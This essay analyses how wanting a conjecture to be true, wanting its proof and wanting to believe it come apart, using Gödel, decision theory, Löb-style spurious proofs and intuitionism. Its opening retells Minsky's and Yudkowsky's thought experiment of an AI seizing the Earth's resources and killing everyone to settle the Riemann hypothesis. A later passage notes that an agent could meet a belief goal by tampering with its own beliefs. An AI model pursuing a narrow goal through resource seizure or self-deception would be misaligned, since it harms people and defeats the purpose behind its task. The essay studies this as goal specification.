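# Wanting a theorem to be true, wanting its proof, and wanting to believe it

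## What are the three goals, and how can they come apart?

A conjecture is a mathematical statement that someone has proposed as true without yet having a proof. People who care about a conjecture may hope that it is true, and they usually also want to see a proof and be confident of the answer. These wishes rarely conflict in ordinary mathematical work, because a correct proof guarantees that the statement is true and normally convinces its readers. But an agent with a single, exactly specified goal has to aim at only one of the three, and it can achieve that one without achieving the others.

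The standard example is a thought experiment from Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory. He suggested that a program built to solve the Riemann hypothesis might take over all the Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of the prime numbers, in 1859. It stayed open until the November 2026 proof that Williams (2026) describes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

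Later writers retold the story with different verbs. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) has someone ask an AI to "solve" the hypothesis. The AI turns all the matter in the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged for computing, and kills everyone in the process. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the machine the final goal of "evaluating" the hypothesis, in a passage that Alper (2025) reproduces in the lecture slides *Mathematics and AI*. An entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, uses "prove" and adds that the idea possibly originates with Minsky.

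These verbs describe different tasks. If the hypothesis is false, a machine that has to prove it fails, but one that has to evaluate it can succeed with a disproof, and Bostrom treats "proof or disproof" as the intended outcome. "Solve" could mean either. The verbs also don't specify what kind of fact would make the machine successful. It could be a fact about numbers (that the hypothesis is true), the presence of a certain string of symbols in the machine's memory, or the machine's belief that the hypothesis is true.

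Yudkowsky traces the catastrophe to the instruction's also omitting the larger purpose that a solution serves for the person who asks. That person has someone to report the answer to, and nobody wants it badly enough to kill six billion people. An AI that considered this purpose would notice that its plan kills the person who asked for the proof. If the programmers make the solution the AI's only ultimate goal, they leave that purpose out. All three readings leave it out too, since none of them requires that any human ever learn the answer.

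### Sentences, proofs and degrees of belief

In logic, a *sentence* is a statement in an exactly defined language that leaves no variable open. For example, "there are infinitely many primes" is a sentence, but "n is prime" is not one until we specify n. Let p be any sentence about the whole numbers. On the usual view, p is either true or false, and was so before anyone thought of it.

A *formal system* consists of axioms and rules of inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* also requires that a mechanical procedure be able to tell whether a given statement is an axiom and whether a given step follows a rule. Peano arithmetic, the standard system for the whole numbers, meets this condition, as does ZFC, a system of set theory strong enough for all ordinary mathematics. A machine can therefore check any finite sequence of formulas line by line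 and decide whether it is a proof in the system. A *proof object* is such a sequence written as a finite string. A *checker* is a procedure or program that accepts or rejects a proof object for a given sentence.

Checking a proof is very different from finding one. Suber, in *Gödel's Proof*, warns against confusing a test for being a proof, which these systems have, with a test for being a theorem, which they usually lack. A machine can run through all finite strings in order of length and apply the checker to each. The search eventually ends if p has a proof. Otherwise it goes on forever, and the machine can never learn from the search alone that no proof exists. A machine like Bostrom's would value computers so highly partly because more of them would let it check more strings per second.

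Lean, the software in which the Riemann proof exists, is a *proof assistant*, a program in which people write proofs for a computer to check. Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that Lean tests whether each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results in the system. Its *kernel* is the small part that does the checking and that users have to trust. The kernel checks the proof of a *formal statement*, which is the theorem as someone has written it in Lean's language. People still have to judge whether that is the theorem they meant.

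A formal system is *sound* if every sentence it proves is true, and a checker is sound if it never accepts a string as proof of a false sentence. Consistency is weaker, because a consistent system never proves both a sentence and its negation but may still prove some false sentences.

*Credence* is degree of belief, on a scale from 0 (certainty that p is false) to 1 (certainty that p is true). A credence in between can make sense even when mathematics has already fixed whether p is true. Someone who picks a 200-digit number at random can sensibly give a credence of about 1 in 460 to its being prime before testing it, since that is roughly the share of primes among numbers of that size. A test then moves the credence close to 0 or 1. Philosophers and computer scientists use the term *logical uncertainty* for uncertainty about a sentence whose truth is already settled but which the agent has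 not yet worked out.

### The goals stated exactly

Take an agent A, a sentence p, a sound formal system F and a threshold θ between 0 and 1.

- With a *truth goal*, A succeeds exactly when p is true, whatever anyone believes or has written down.
- With a *proof goal*, A succeeds exactly when A holds a string π that is a correct proof of p in F.
- With a *belief goal*, A succeeds exactly when cr(p) ≥ θ, where cr(p) is A's credence in p. The cause of the credence is irrelevant.

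The first goal requires only that the theorem be true, which doesn't involve the agent. The second depends on whether the agent has a proof, and the third on how confident the agent is that the theorem is true. Both of those can change from one day to the next.

The definition of the proof goal has to name F in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that any sentence unprovable in one system is trivially provable in another, one that includes it as an axiom. An agent free to choose its own system could therefore "prove" p in a single line. Requiring the system to be sound blocks this trick only when p is false, because adding a true axiom to a sound system leaves it sound. Anyone who wants an informative proof has to specify the allowed axioms before the agent starts.

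Whether an agent has achieved the belief goal also depends on the threshold θ. At θ = 0.9, a mathematician who finds the numerical evidence for a conjecture persuasive may already have succeeded. At θ = 0.999999, perhaps only a checked proof would be enough. An agent that never becomes completely certain of anything can never reach θ = 1.

The *accuracy goal* is similar to the belief goal, but an agent with this goal wants its credence in p to match the truth, so near 1 if p is true and near 0 if p is false. Bostrom's "evaluate" fits this goal fairly well, though it could instead fit a two-sided proof goal, which a proof of either p or not-p would satisfy. The belief goal is one-sided because only a high credence in p satisfies it. An agent with excellent reasons for a credence of 0.01 in a false p has done well by the standard of accuracy but has failed at its belief goal.

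### Which success brings which

Meeting one of the three goals guarantees meeting another in only one case. If an agent has a correct proof of p in a sound system, then p is true, so whenever the proof goal is met, the truth goal is too.

The reverse fails because a true sentence may have a proof that nobody has found yet, or no proof in F at all. The Riemann hypothesis may be an example of the first case, since it has gone unproved for more than 160 years.

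Kurt Gödel showed that the second situation is unavoidable. Let F be any consistent formal system that can carry out a modest amount of arithmetic. Gödel assigned numbers to formulas and proofs, so that "this string is a proof of that sentence" becomes a claim about numbers that F can verify in each particular case. He then constructed a sentence G such that F proves that G holds if and only if no number codes a proof of G in F. Suppose F proved G. Some number would then code that proof, and F could verify this, so F would also prove the negation of G, which a consistent system cannot do. So F does not prove G, and since G is true exactly when F has no proof of it, G is true.

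This is Gödel's first incompleteness theorem in outline. The full theorem adds that F does not prove the negation of G either, given an assumption slightly stronger than consistency. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a variant of G for which consistency is enough. The theorem does not identify a truth that is unprovable in every system, since adding G to F as an axiom gives a system that proves G. Still, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, some truths of arithmetic have no proof even in ZFC, and proving them would take methods beyond those that mathematicians today consider unproblematic.

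Gödel's sentence G also shows why the proof goal needs a sound system, not just a consistent one. Because F does not prove G, we can add the negation of G to F as an axiom and the resulting system will still be consistent, even though the new axiom is false. A string could then pass every mechanical check for a proof in that system and still end in a false statement.

Belief has no such logical tie to truth or proof. People strongly believe some sentences that are false and some that have no proof, and they sometimes read a correct proof without being convinced.

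### Cases

A sentence can be true or false, and an agent may or may not have a proof of it and may or may not believe it, which gives eight combinations. Soundness rules out the two in which the agent has a correct proof of a false sentence. There are historical examples of each of the other six. Gödel sentences need a separate seventh case because no proof of them exists in the relevant formal system, rather than one existing that the agent lacks.

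| Sentence, and who is considering it | True? | Correct proof in hand? | Believed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cantor's line-and-square theorem, Cantor and Dedekind in July 1877 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Monty Hall answer, Paul Erdős in 1995 | Yes | Yes, though Erdős rejected it | No |
| The Riemann hypothesis, most mathematicians before November 2026 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cantor's line-and-square theorem, Cantor in January 1874 | Yes | No | No |
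| The Gödel sentence of ZFC, a logician confident that ZFC is consistent | Yes, if ZFC is consistent | None exists in ZFC | Yes |
| Euler's conjecture on sums of powers, Euler in 1769 | No | No | Yes, presumably |
| The same conjecture, anyone who has checked the 1966 counterexample | No | No | No |

The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that a certain class of solutions to an equation all lie on one line. According to *Levent Alpöge's AI-assisted Riemann proof claim runs to more than 17 million lines* (2026), computation had shown that more than 12 trillion of them do. That is a great deal of evidence, but it leaves infinitely many solutions unexamined. It could reasonably have satisfied a mathematician's belief goal, even one with a fairly high threshold, without bringing the proof goal any nearer.

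Euler's conjecture is a warning about evidence of that kind. Leonhard Euler proposed in 1769 that, for n greater than 2, it takes at least n nth powers to add up to another nth power. On this view no four fifth powers sum to a fifth power. The conjecture lasted, as Open Culture (2018) puts it, for 200 years. Then Lander and Parkin (1966), in *Counterexample to Euler's Conjecture on Sums of Like Powers*, reported what a direct search on a CDC 6600 computer had found:

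27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Both sides come to 61,917,364,224. Lander and Parkin describe this as the smallest instance, so testing every fifth power up to 143⁵ would have turned up no four-term sum that contradicted Euler. The equation is a complete disproof that a reader can check with a calculator. If a claim about all whole numbers can be tested case by case by a machine, and it is false, it always has such a disproof, because one failing case is enough. True claims of this kind are not guaranteed to have a proof, as Gödel's G demonstrates.

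The same goals can be achieved for the Gödel sentence of ZFC as once could be for the Riemann hypothesis, but for a different reason. ZFC proves that its Gödel sentence is equivalent to the claim that ZFC is consistent. A logician who trusts that reasoning should be equally confident of both, and may well be confident enough to achieve a belief goal about the sentence. But more computing power will never make it possible to prove the sentence in ZFC unless ZFC is inconsistent, in which case it proves everything and its proofs are worthless.

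Disbelief despite a proof is rarer, but the Monty Hall problem provoked a lot of it. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car and the others goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch to the remaining door. Switching wins two times in three, because it wins whenever the first pick was wrong. When Marilyn vos Savant published this answer in a magazine column, more than 1,000 people with PhDs wrote in to object, according to an account from Utah State University. The famous mathematician Erdős heard the problem in 1995 from Andrew Vazsonyi, who tells the story in *Which Door Has the Cadillac?* (1999). According to the Utah State account, Erdős rejected even a rigorous proof and accepted the answer only after watching a computer simulation. The simulation is much weaker evidence than the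 proof, so what makes a particular person more confident need not be what logically settles the matter.

Writers on mathematics more often cite Georg Cantor for this kind of disbelief, probably wrongly. His theorem states that the points of a square can be paired one-to-one with the points of a line segment, so in this sense the square has no more points than the segment. In a letter to Richard Dedekind on 29 June 1877, Cantor wrote "je le vois, mais je ne le crois pas" (I see it, but I don't believe it). Gouvêa (2011), in *Was Cantor Surprised?*, argues from the whole correspondence that Cantor was sure of the theorem by then but doubted his proof.

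The letters support Gouvêa. When Cantor posed the question in January 1874, he felt so sure the answer was no that a proof seemed almost unnecessary. On 20 June 1877 he sent Dedekind an argument that the answer was yes. He wrote the two coordinates of a point in the square as decimals, 0.abc… and 0.αβγ…, and interleaved their digits to get a single number, 0.aαbβcγ…. When a number had two decimal expansions, he always chose the one ending in endless 9s. Two days later Dedekind replied that numbers such as 0.120101010101… then correspond to no point of the square, because the first coordinate would have to be 0.1000…, which Cantor's rule forbids. Cantor answered by postcard that the objection affected "only the proof, not the content". He sent a more complicated proof on 25 June, and on the 29th, while waiting for Dedekind's verdict, he wrote the famous sentence and spelled out the most troublesome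 step. On 2 July Dedekind reported that he had found no gap.

Cantor therefore had two credences that moved separately, one in the theorem and one in the claim that his argument proved it. Only the first appears in the definition of the belief goal. The second matters to an agent with a proof goal, which can think it has succeeded when it has failed, or succeed without knowing it. Cantor mistakenly thought he had a proof on 20 June, and by 29 June he had one but could not be sure that it was correct.

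Because of these differences, the goals can fail in different ways. One is *belief tampering*, which changes a belief regardless of whether it is true, as a drug or an edit to a machine's memory might. Another comes with *testimony*, someone else's assertion taken as a reason to believe, which Cantor was waiting for from Dedekind. The last is reliance on a verifier, the person or program that checks a string of symbols and accepts it as a proof.

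## Can an agent do anything to make a theorem true?

An agent with a proof goal can search for a proof, and one with a belief goal can try to raise its credence in p. It is harder to say what an agent with a truth goal should do, because p is about numbers, which the agent cannot change.

Aristotle's distinction between wishing and choosing in the *Nicomachean Ethics* fits this case. People can wish for the impossible, such as immortality, and for things outside their control, such as a particular athlete's victory. But they choose and deliberate about only what they think they can bring about themselves. One of his examples of something nobody deliberates about is the incommensurability of a square's diagonal and side, which means that no unit of length, however small, fits a whole number of times into both. He also says that nobody deliberates about the solstices and that no Spartan deliberates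 about the best constitution for the Scythians.

Aristotle also says in passing that mathematical investigation is not deliberation. A mathematician can still deliberate about which lemma to try next or whether to pay for computer time, but these are means of getting a proof, which effort can sometimes produce. So by Aristotle's test, an agent can choose to pursue a proof of p but can only wish for p to be true.

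### Why a truth goal gives no reason to act

Modern decision theory reaches the same result by calculation. Its orthodox rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains, is to prefer the option with the greatest expected value. Let the agent's utility be 1 if p is true and 0 otherwise, and write cr(p | a) for its credence in p on the supposition that it performs act a. The expected utility of a is then

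EU(a) = 1 × cr(p | a) + 0 × cr(not-p | a) = cr(p | a).

If the agent knows that its acts have no bearing on p, then cr(p | a) equals cr(p) for every a, and all acts have the same expected utility. An agent with a credence of 0.6 in p has an expected utility of 0.6 whether it searches for a proof, sleeps or turns the solar system into computers.

A truth goal therefore can't explain why the machine in Minsky's story builds supercomputers. This doesn't make such a machine safe, because an indifferent agent has no reason to avoid building them either, and any other preference will break the tie. Suppose its utility also includes a bonus of 0.001 for every computer it owns. Since cr(p) adds the same amount to the value of every act, the agent will behave exactly as if it cared only about owning computers.

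The chance of showing that p is true does not make a search for a proof worth anything to this agent, because its expected credence in p after the search is the same as its credence now. Suppose its credence is 0.6 and it sees a 0.3 chance of finding a proof within a year. Success would raise its credence to 1. Failure would be evidence against p and lower its credence to 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The average, weighted by probability, is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.43, which is again 0.6.

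The same holds for any way of finding out. The *value of information* is the amount by which learning something raises the expected utility of the agent's best available act. When the information is free, this value is normally never negative. Philosophers usually credit the proof to I. J. Good, who published it in 1967, though Ramsey (1990), in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note that appeared in print 60 years after Frank Ramsey's death, had already proved it. If e ranges over the possible answers to a question, the theorem states that

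Σ cr(e) × max EU(a | e) ≥ max EU(a),

where each maximum is over the available acts. On the left the agent picks the best act for each answer, and on the right it picks one act for all of them.

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, explain the proof with a comparison to taxes. Suppose a government wants its citizens' total income after tax to be as high as possible. It can impose one tax regime on the whole country or give each state the regime that works best there. The second policy can't do worse, because no state does worse under it. The states correspond to the possible answers and the regimes to acts. For an agent with a truth goal, every act gives the same result under any given answer, so the agent gains nothing by fitting its act to the answer. Both sides of the inequality equal cr(p), and the value of information is zero. The agent would have no reason to listen to an infallible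 oracle offering to reveal whether p is true, and if it disliked spending money even slightly, it would refuse to pay a cent for the answer.

### Goals that depend on the answer

Finding out whether p is true becomes useful when the agent has to do something that depends on p. Suppose its goal is to build X if p is true and Y if p is false, with utility 1 for building the right one and 0 for the wrong one. At a credence of 0.7 in p, it should build X, which has an expected utility of 0.7. If it could first find out for certain whether p is true, it would always build the right one and its expected utility would be 1, so finding out is worth 0.3 in expected utility.

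Information is worth less when it is less reliable, and below a certain reliability it is worth nothing. The table shows what happens if the agent can first run a test that returns "yes" or "no" and is equally reliable whether p is true or false.

| Test available | Builds after "yes" | Builds after "no" | Expected utility | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.70 (builds X) | – |
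| Right 65% of the time | X | X | 0.70 | 0 |
| Right 80% of the time | X | Y | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Always right | X | Y | 1.00 | 0.30 |

A "no" from the 65% test lowers the agent's credence in p only to about 0.56, so it builds X anyway. A "no" from the 80% test lowers its credence to about 0.37, so the agent switches to Y. The Stanford page *Value-of-Information* gives the general rule that information has no value if it won't change the decision.

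Richard Jeffrey's 1965 book *The Logic of Decision* is the source of much of this theory. According to Jeffrey, someone who adopts a plan to do one thing if a condition holds and another if it doesn't must be nearly sure of following the plan in either case. They must also expect to learn which case they are in, so that their credence in the condition moves close to 0 or 1. A truth goal doesn't require this expectation, because no decision depends on the answer.

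Even with a conditional goal, looking at free evidence isn't always wise. Ahmed and Salow imagine an unmarked clock with one hand that can point in 60 directions. A glance narrows the position down to the true one and its two neighbors, but the person looking can't tell exactly which three positions those are. They can buy a bet on "odd" or a bet on "even", each of which costs 60 cents and pays $1, and they can look before deciding. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even, so the person becomes two-thirds confident of "even" and buys the losing bet. The same happens at every position. Ahmed and Salow conclude that the better advice is to make your act depend on the answer to the question, and to look first only when looking achieves this. Their case relies on evidence that people can receive without knowing exactly what they have received. A proof checker's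 "accept" and "reject" are easy to tell apart, so an agent using one should be in the ordinary situation, where free information does no harm.

### What a desire for a theorem is about

So far the agent has had a credence of 0.6 or 0.7 in p, but one widely used theory of content rules this out. On the *possible-worlds* view, the content of a sentence is the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Mathematical truths hold in every possible world, so they all have the same content. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, wanting it to be true would then be the same desire as wanting 2 + 2 to equal 4. False mathematical sentences hold in no world, so they also share a single content. Euler's conjecture about powers is false, so when he hoped it was true, he would have been hoping that 2 + 2 equals 5.

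This is hard to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares "2 + 2 = 4" with "Equilateral triangles are equiangular". They are true in the same possible worlds but don't seem to mean the same thing, because only the first is about the sum of two and two.

The view also rules out mathematical ignorance. If p holds in every world or in none, any assignment of probabilities to worlds will give p a probability of 1 or 0. An agent with a truth goal would still be indifferent between acts, since all of them would be worth 1 or all would be worth 0. But an agent with a conditional goal would have no use for a test, because it would already know whether p is true. To explain why anyone would seek the answer to a mathematical question, we need a different account of what people believe and want.

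One repair is to use finer-grained contents. We could include a sentence's subject matter in its content, or add "impossible worlds" in which some mathematical falsehoods hold, so that there are worlds where 2 + 2 is 4 but the Riemann hypothesis is false. But it is hard to decide how fine-grained contents should be. If there is a world for every combination of sentences, there will be one where "q and r" is true and "r and q" is not, and the two will count as different things to want, even though nobody wants one without the other.

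The other repair is to attach credences to sentences instead of sets of worlds, which allows for logical uncertainty. This fits how mathematicians talk about conjectures, but it breaks the usual rules of probability and can cost the agent money. Suppose that A implies B, but the agent hasn't noticed, gives each a credence of 0.5, and treats them as independent. It will then think 50 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if A is false, and 25 cents fair for one that pays $1 if A and B are both true. A better logician buys both tickets from the agent for 75 cents. Because A implies B, exactly one of them has to pay out, so the agent is certain to lose 25 cents. However, the agent could lose the same money to someone with inside information about an ordinary fact, and no real reasoner can avoid such losses by knowing every consequence of its beliefs.

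With either repair, someone can hope for p in particular. The indifference argument still holds, because it assumes nothing about p except that the agent's acts have no bearing on it.

### Good news that nobody can bring about

An agent can be indifferent between all its acts and still care a great deal about p. Jeffrey defines the *desirability* of a proposition as the agent's expected utility supposing that the proposition is true. Desirability applies to any proposition, including those the agent can't influence, so a person can prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one while knowing that they can't change the weather. For an agent with a truth goal, p has a desirability of 1 and not-p has a desirability of 0, which is as strong a preference as its utilities allow. "I hold a correct proof of p" also has a desirability of 1, because a correct proof guarantees that p is true. The agent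 would welcome that news, but it can only choose to search for a proof, and searching has a desirability of cr(p), like everything else it could do.

Philosophers often call desirability *news value*, because it measures how much the agent would welcome learning that something is true. A tautology such as "it is raining or it isn't" is no news to anyone, so it is the natural point of comparison. For an agent with a truth goal, a tautology has a desirability of cr(p). Learning that p is true is therefore better than no news by 1 − cr(p), and learning that p is false is worse than no news by cr(p). At a credence of 0.6, these differences are 0.4 and 0.6. At 0.99, they are 0.01 and 0.99. Once the agent is certain of p, p is no more desirable than a tautology.

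This looks paradoxical because it suggests that people stop valuing a theorem once they are sure of it. Orri Stefánsson has used a similar observation to argue that, contrary to what other philosophers have claimed, Jeffrey's theory doesn't support the principle that learning a proposition leaves its desirability unchanged. Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, replies that the conflict comes from using two scales. If we keep the values of the possible worlds fixed, p is as desirable after the agent learns it as before. If we instead reset the scale so that a tautology always scores zero, p drops to zero once the agent is certain of it. Schwarz compares this choice to the one between Celsius and Fahrenheit and warns against drawing substantive conclusions from it.

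Both scales are useful. Schwarz borrows a case from the philosopher Richard Bradley in which A and B are independent and each is worth $5 to someone. If that person already has B, they should pay $5 for A, not $10, as the reset scale implies. But the desirability of having both is a better guide to how happy they would be to learn A on the supposition that B is true. Someone who has been certain of the Riemann hypothesis since November 2026 can therefore be as glad as ever that it is true, even though hearing it again would tell them nothing new.

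### Does it matter if nobody notices?

By definition, an agent meets a truth goal whenever p is true, even if it never finds out. Philosophers of well-being have argued for decades about whether satisfying a desire in this way does a person any good. In their best-known mathematical example, Shelly Kagan imagines someone who wants the number of atoms in the universe to be prime, and asks whether that person is any better off if it is.

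Lukas (2010), in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*, answers yes. On the theory Lukas defends, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get whatever they want. Each satisfied desire adds its intensity to the total and each frustrated one subtracts it, whether or not the person feels or knows anything. If someone wants a number to be prime and it is, the combination of the desire and the fact is good for them, not the primeness alone. If Riemann wanted his hypothesis to be true, and it is true, its truth made his life better on this theory, although he died in 1866 without knowing.

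Lukas supports this with cases of unnoticed harm. In one, from Joel Feinberg, Judy spends 30 years building an institution that collapses in disgrace a month before she dies, and her friends hide the collapse from her. Many people think it made her life go worse, although it never affected her experience. If frustrated desires can harm people without their knowledge, it would be odd if satisfied ones could never benefit them in the same way. This gives Lukas a reason to accept the verdict about atoms, but Judy's case is more persuasive. Her loss may seem bad for her because her desire was about her life's work, and not simply because a desire was frustrated.

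*Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* defends the opposite view, that a satisfied desire benefits people only while they are aware that it is satisfied. The paper imagines someone whose desires are all satisfied but who has misleading evidence that none of them are. This person is miserable every day, so it seems absurd to call them perfectly well off. The paper also argues that anyone who rejects the awareness requirement should be indifferent to learning whether their desires are satisfied, and should gladly accept a dollar to forget that all of them are.

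This objection restates the earlier point that information has zero value to the agent. The result is strange as an account of human well-being, but an agent with a truth goal and a slight liking for money would behave exactly this way, and the definition of the goal doesn't make that a mistake. Adding the awareness requirement gives the agent a different goal, which it meets only if p is true and it is aware that p is true. It could then improve its chances of meeting this goal by looking for a proof.

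Chris Heathwood's theory is further from the truth goal. As *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* reports it, a person benefits from a desire if and only if they believe it is satisfied, even if the belief is false. Applied to a conjecture, this amounts to a belief goal. The paper objects that the theory would make self-deception a sensible way to improve one's life whenever it is easier than getting what one wants. Heathwood accepts a closely related consequence, that a machine could make people well off by giving them false beliefs about their lives, because he thinks the best versions of the desire theory and hedonism are the same theory.

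A simpler explanation of why unnoticed success seems so empty is that people who want p to be true usually also want to know that it is. On this account, the person in the atom case has one satisfied desire and one frustrated one. The paper attributes this explanation to Yu (2022) and rejects it, objecting that it makes the person moderately well off, when intuitively they get no benefit at all. The explanation seems more plausible for mathematicians, since most of them clearly have both desires. It also keeps the two desires separate instead of making knowledge part of the first.

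### Sentences about the agent itself

The indifference argument depends on the assumption that cr(p | a) = cr(p) for every act a, which is false for some mathematical sentences. Suppose the agent is a deterministic computer program, A, and let s be the sentence "A outputs 7 when it runs on this problem". What a program outputs on a given input is a mathematical fact, just like the result of a long multiplication. But here A's own reasoning is the computation that produces the result. A's credence in s is 1 conditional on outputting 7 and 0 conditional on outputting 8. If A has a truth goal about s, it should output 7, and s will then be true.

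In one sense A has changed nothing, because its code and input determined the output all along. Jeffrey suggests that ordinary human deliberation may be similar, since asking "What do I really want to do?" is often a way of discovering which option one is already committed to. He also says that a decision differs from a question of fact because deliberation, not observation, changes the agent's probabilities. A's credence in s should therefore change when it works out what it would be best to do, whereas its credence in a sentence about primes should change when it learns something about primes.

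These sentences can look unrelated to the agent. Gödel's method of coding turns statements about programs into statements about numbers. Since Yuri Matiyasevich's work in 1970, mathematicians have known how to write, for any program and output, a polynomial equation that has a whole-number solution exactly when the program gives that output. A could therefore settle whether such an equation has a solution by deciding what to output, and might not recognize that the equation describes its own behavior.

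Reasoning about one's own acts can also go wrong in a way that reasoning about primes can't. Suppose A must take either $5 or $10, and decides by searching a sound system F for proofs about what each choice would lead to. Let S be the sentence "If A takes the $5, it gets $5, and if A takes the $10, it gets nothing." In formal logic, an "if–then" statement is true whenever its first part is false. So if A takes the $5, S is true, but its second half is true only because A doesn't take the $10.

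Suppose A finds a proof of S. S makes the $5 look better, so A takes it, and S is therefore true. For suitable designs of A, this reasoning can be carried out in F, so F proves "if S has a proof in F, then S". By a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955, F proves S whenever it proves a statement of this form. A proof of S therefore exists, and A finds it and takes the $5 instead of the $10.

Researchers call this a *spurious proof*, although it is a correct proof of a true sentence. The mistake is to read S as a description of what would happen if A took the $10. The same mistake can make an agent judge its acts by their supposed effect on p, even when they have none. If A can prove that it won't perform act b, it can also prove both "if A does b, then p is false" and "if A does b, then p is true". An agent that uses such proofs to compare its options might avoid b for the sake of p, or not,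 depending on which proof it found first.

One known fix is to program A to perform b immediately if it ever finds a proof that it won't. If F is sound, no such proof can then exist within the range that A searches, because A would find it and make its conclusion false. This prevents some spurious proofs, but it doesn't explain what it means in general for a mathematical fact to be independent of an agent's choice. The indifference argument assumes that independence, which is safe for sentences about primes but needs checking for sentences about programs like A.

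### Goals whose satisfaction no program can compute

A program can't always compute whether an agent has met its goal, which raises the question of how the agent could use such a goal to make decisions. The Alignment Forum post *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (abramdemski, 2020) criticizes the common assumption that a rational agent has a utility function that computes a number from a complete description of the physical world. If the description is an infinite string of 0s and 1s, a program can read only finitely many of them before it answers. This rules out some simple preferences. Suppose an agent gets 10 units of utility if it ever presses a certain button and loses 10 if it never does. A program reading the world's history day by day can stop once it reaches the day of the button press, but if that day never comes, it will keep reading forever.

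A truth goal about a single sentence p passes this test trivially. Whether p is true doesn't depend on the physical world, so the utility is the same in every world. Either a program that always prints 1 or a program that always prints 0 computes it, but the agent may have no way of telling which. The problem is serious for an agent that has to handle any sentence it is given, because no program can sort all the sentences of arithmetic into true and false. A proof goal without a deadline, by contrast, resembles the button, because a search for a proof that doesn't exist never ends.

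The alternative that abramdemski recommends builds on Jeffrey's theory. The agent assigns expected utilities to events instead of evaluating whole worlds, and updates them as it learns more. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/2 that it will never press the button, 1/4 that it will press it on day 1, 1/8 on day 2, and so on. The expected utility is 0 at the start. After one day without a press, the probability that it will ever press the button falls to 1/3 and the expected utility to about −3.3. After two days, they are 1/5 and −6. The agent can do this without computing whether the button gets pressed. In the same way, an agent with a truth goal needs only a credence in p that it can revise, not a method for deciding p.

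In a review of abramdemski's post, Vanessa Kosoy objects that the expectations can be uncomputable too. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random, and the agent presses the button on day n if the program stops after exactly n steps. This is easy to simulate day by day, but no program can compute to arbitrary precision the probability that the button ever gets pressed. Jeffrey's framework therefore doesn't solve the problem by itself, and an agent with limited computing power will sometimes have to use estimates.

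For such estimates, abramdemski turns to *logical induction*, a method of assigning credences to mathematical sentences so that no efficient betting strategy can exploit them indefinitely. But he concedes that these credences may not converge to the truth about questions such as whether a given program ever stops. An agent can therefore keep expecting such a p to be true when it is false, without ever contradicting itself. If it has only a truth goal, it also has no incentive to try to find out whether p is true.

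### What if truth is just proof?

All of this assumes that p is true or false whether or not anyone has proved it. *Intuitionists*, who belong to the constructivist tradition in mathematics, reject that assumption and explain truth in terms of proof. They also reject the *law of excluded middle*, according to which every statement is either true or false. But they disagree about whether a true statement is one that somebody has proved or one that can be proved, as Raatikainen shows in *Conceptions of truth in intuitionism*. This difference determines whether an agent can do anything about a truth goal.

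L. E. J. Brouwer, who founded intuitionism, mostly took the first view. He held that a mathematical statement becomes true only when someone has carried out the relevant construction in thought. His student Arend Heyting wanted to replace "p is true" with "one knows how to prove p". On this view an agent can make p true by proving it. If nobody else is working on p, the agent that saw a 0.3 chance of finding a proof within a year now gets an expected utility of 0.3 from a year's search and 0 from a year's sleep. A machine with this kind of truth goal would have the same reason to build supercomputers as one with a proof goal. The two goals would still differ slightly, because someone else's proof would make p true without giving the agent a proof.

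The second view is now more common among intuitionists. Dag Prawitz holds that a statement is true if a proof of it exists, whether or not anyone knows of it. The agent's search might then discover a proof but wouldn't create it. Whether p is provable in principle would be as independent of the agent's acts as truth was before, so every act would again have the same expected utility. Heyting had already argued in 1930 that saying "a proof of p exists" brings back the idea of mind-independent existence that intuitionists wanted to avoid.

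Michael Dummett's position is harder to classify. In 1977 he wrote that a constructivist could agree that a true mathematical statement is timelessly true, so that a proof shows it was true all along. But he added that only our actually proving a statement makes "we can prove it" true. Raatikainen takes this as a return to something like Brouwer's view. In the 1990s Dummett, unlike Prawitz, did not accept proofs that exist independently of anyone's knowledge, and he suggested that intuitionists could do without any substantial notion of truth. If they do, it is unclear what a truth goal would be.

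A realist, who thinks that mathematical statements are true or false independently of us, can reply that "true" and "proved" don't mean the same thing. Raatikainen gives an example adapted from Prawitz about twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. It seems right that if somebody has a proof that there are infinitely many twin primes, then somebody knows a great deal about prime numbers. But the mere fact that there are infinitely many twin primes doesn't seem to imply that anybody does. If being true were the same as having been proved, the implication would hold in both cases.

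Brouwer's view also has awkward consequences for logic, several of which Dummett pointed out. For example, we have a method that would show whether an untested 200-digit number is prime or composite, so we may want to say that "it is prime or it is composite" is already true. But nobody has proved that it is prime, and nobody has proved that it is composite, so on Brouwer's view neither half of the statement is true. If we insist on a fully explicit proof before calling anything true, the whole statement isn't true either, and a valid argument can have true premises and a conclusion that stays untrue until someone draws it.

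Realists sometimes also appeal to Gödel's theorem, which seems to provide a truth without a proof, but this argument is weaker. Pataut (1998), in *Incompleteness, Constructivism and Truth*, argues that we can recognize the Gödel sentence as true, given suitable assumptions about the consistency of the formal system. The theorem therefore shows that we can justify mathematical claims the system can't prove, but not that some truths are beyond all possible justification, which a constructivist like Prawitz would have to deny.

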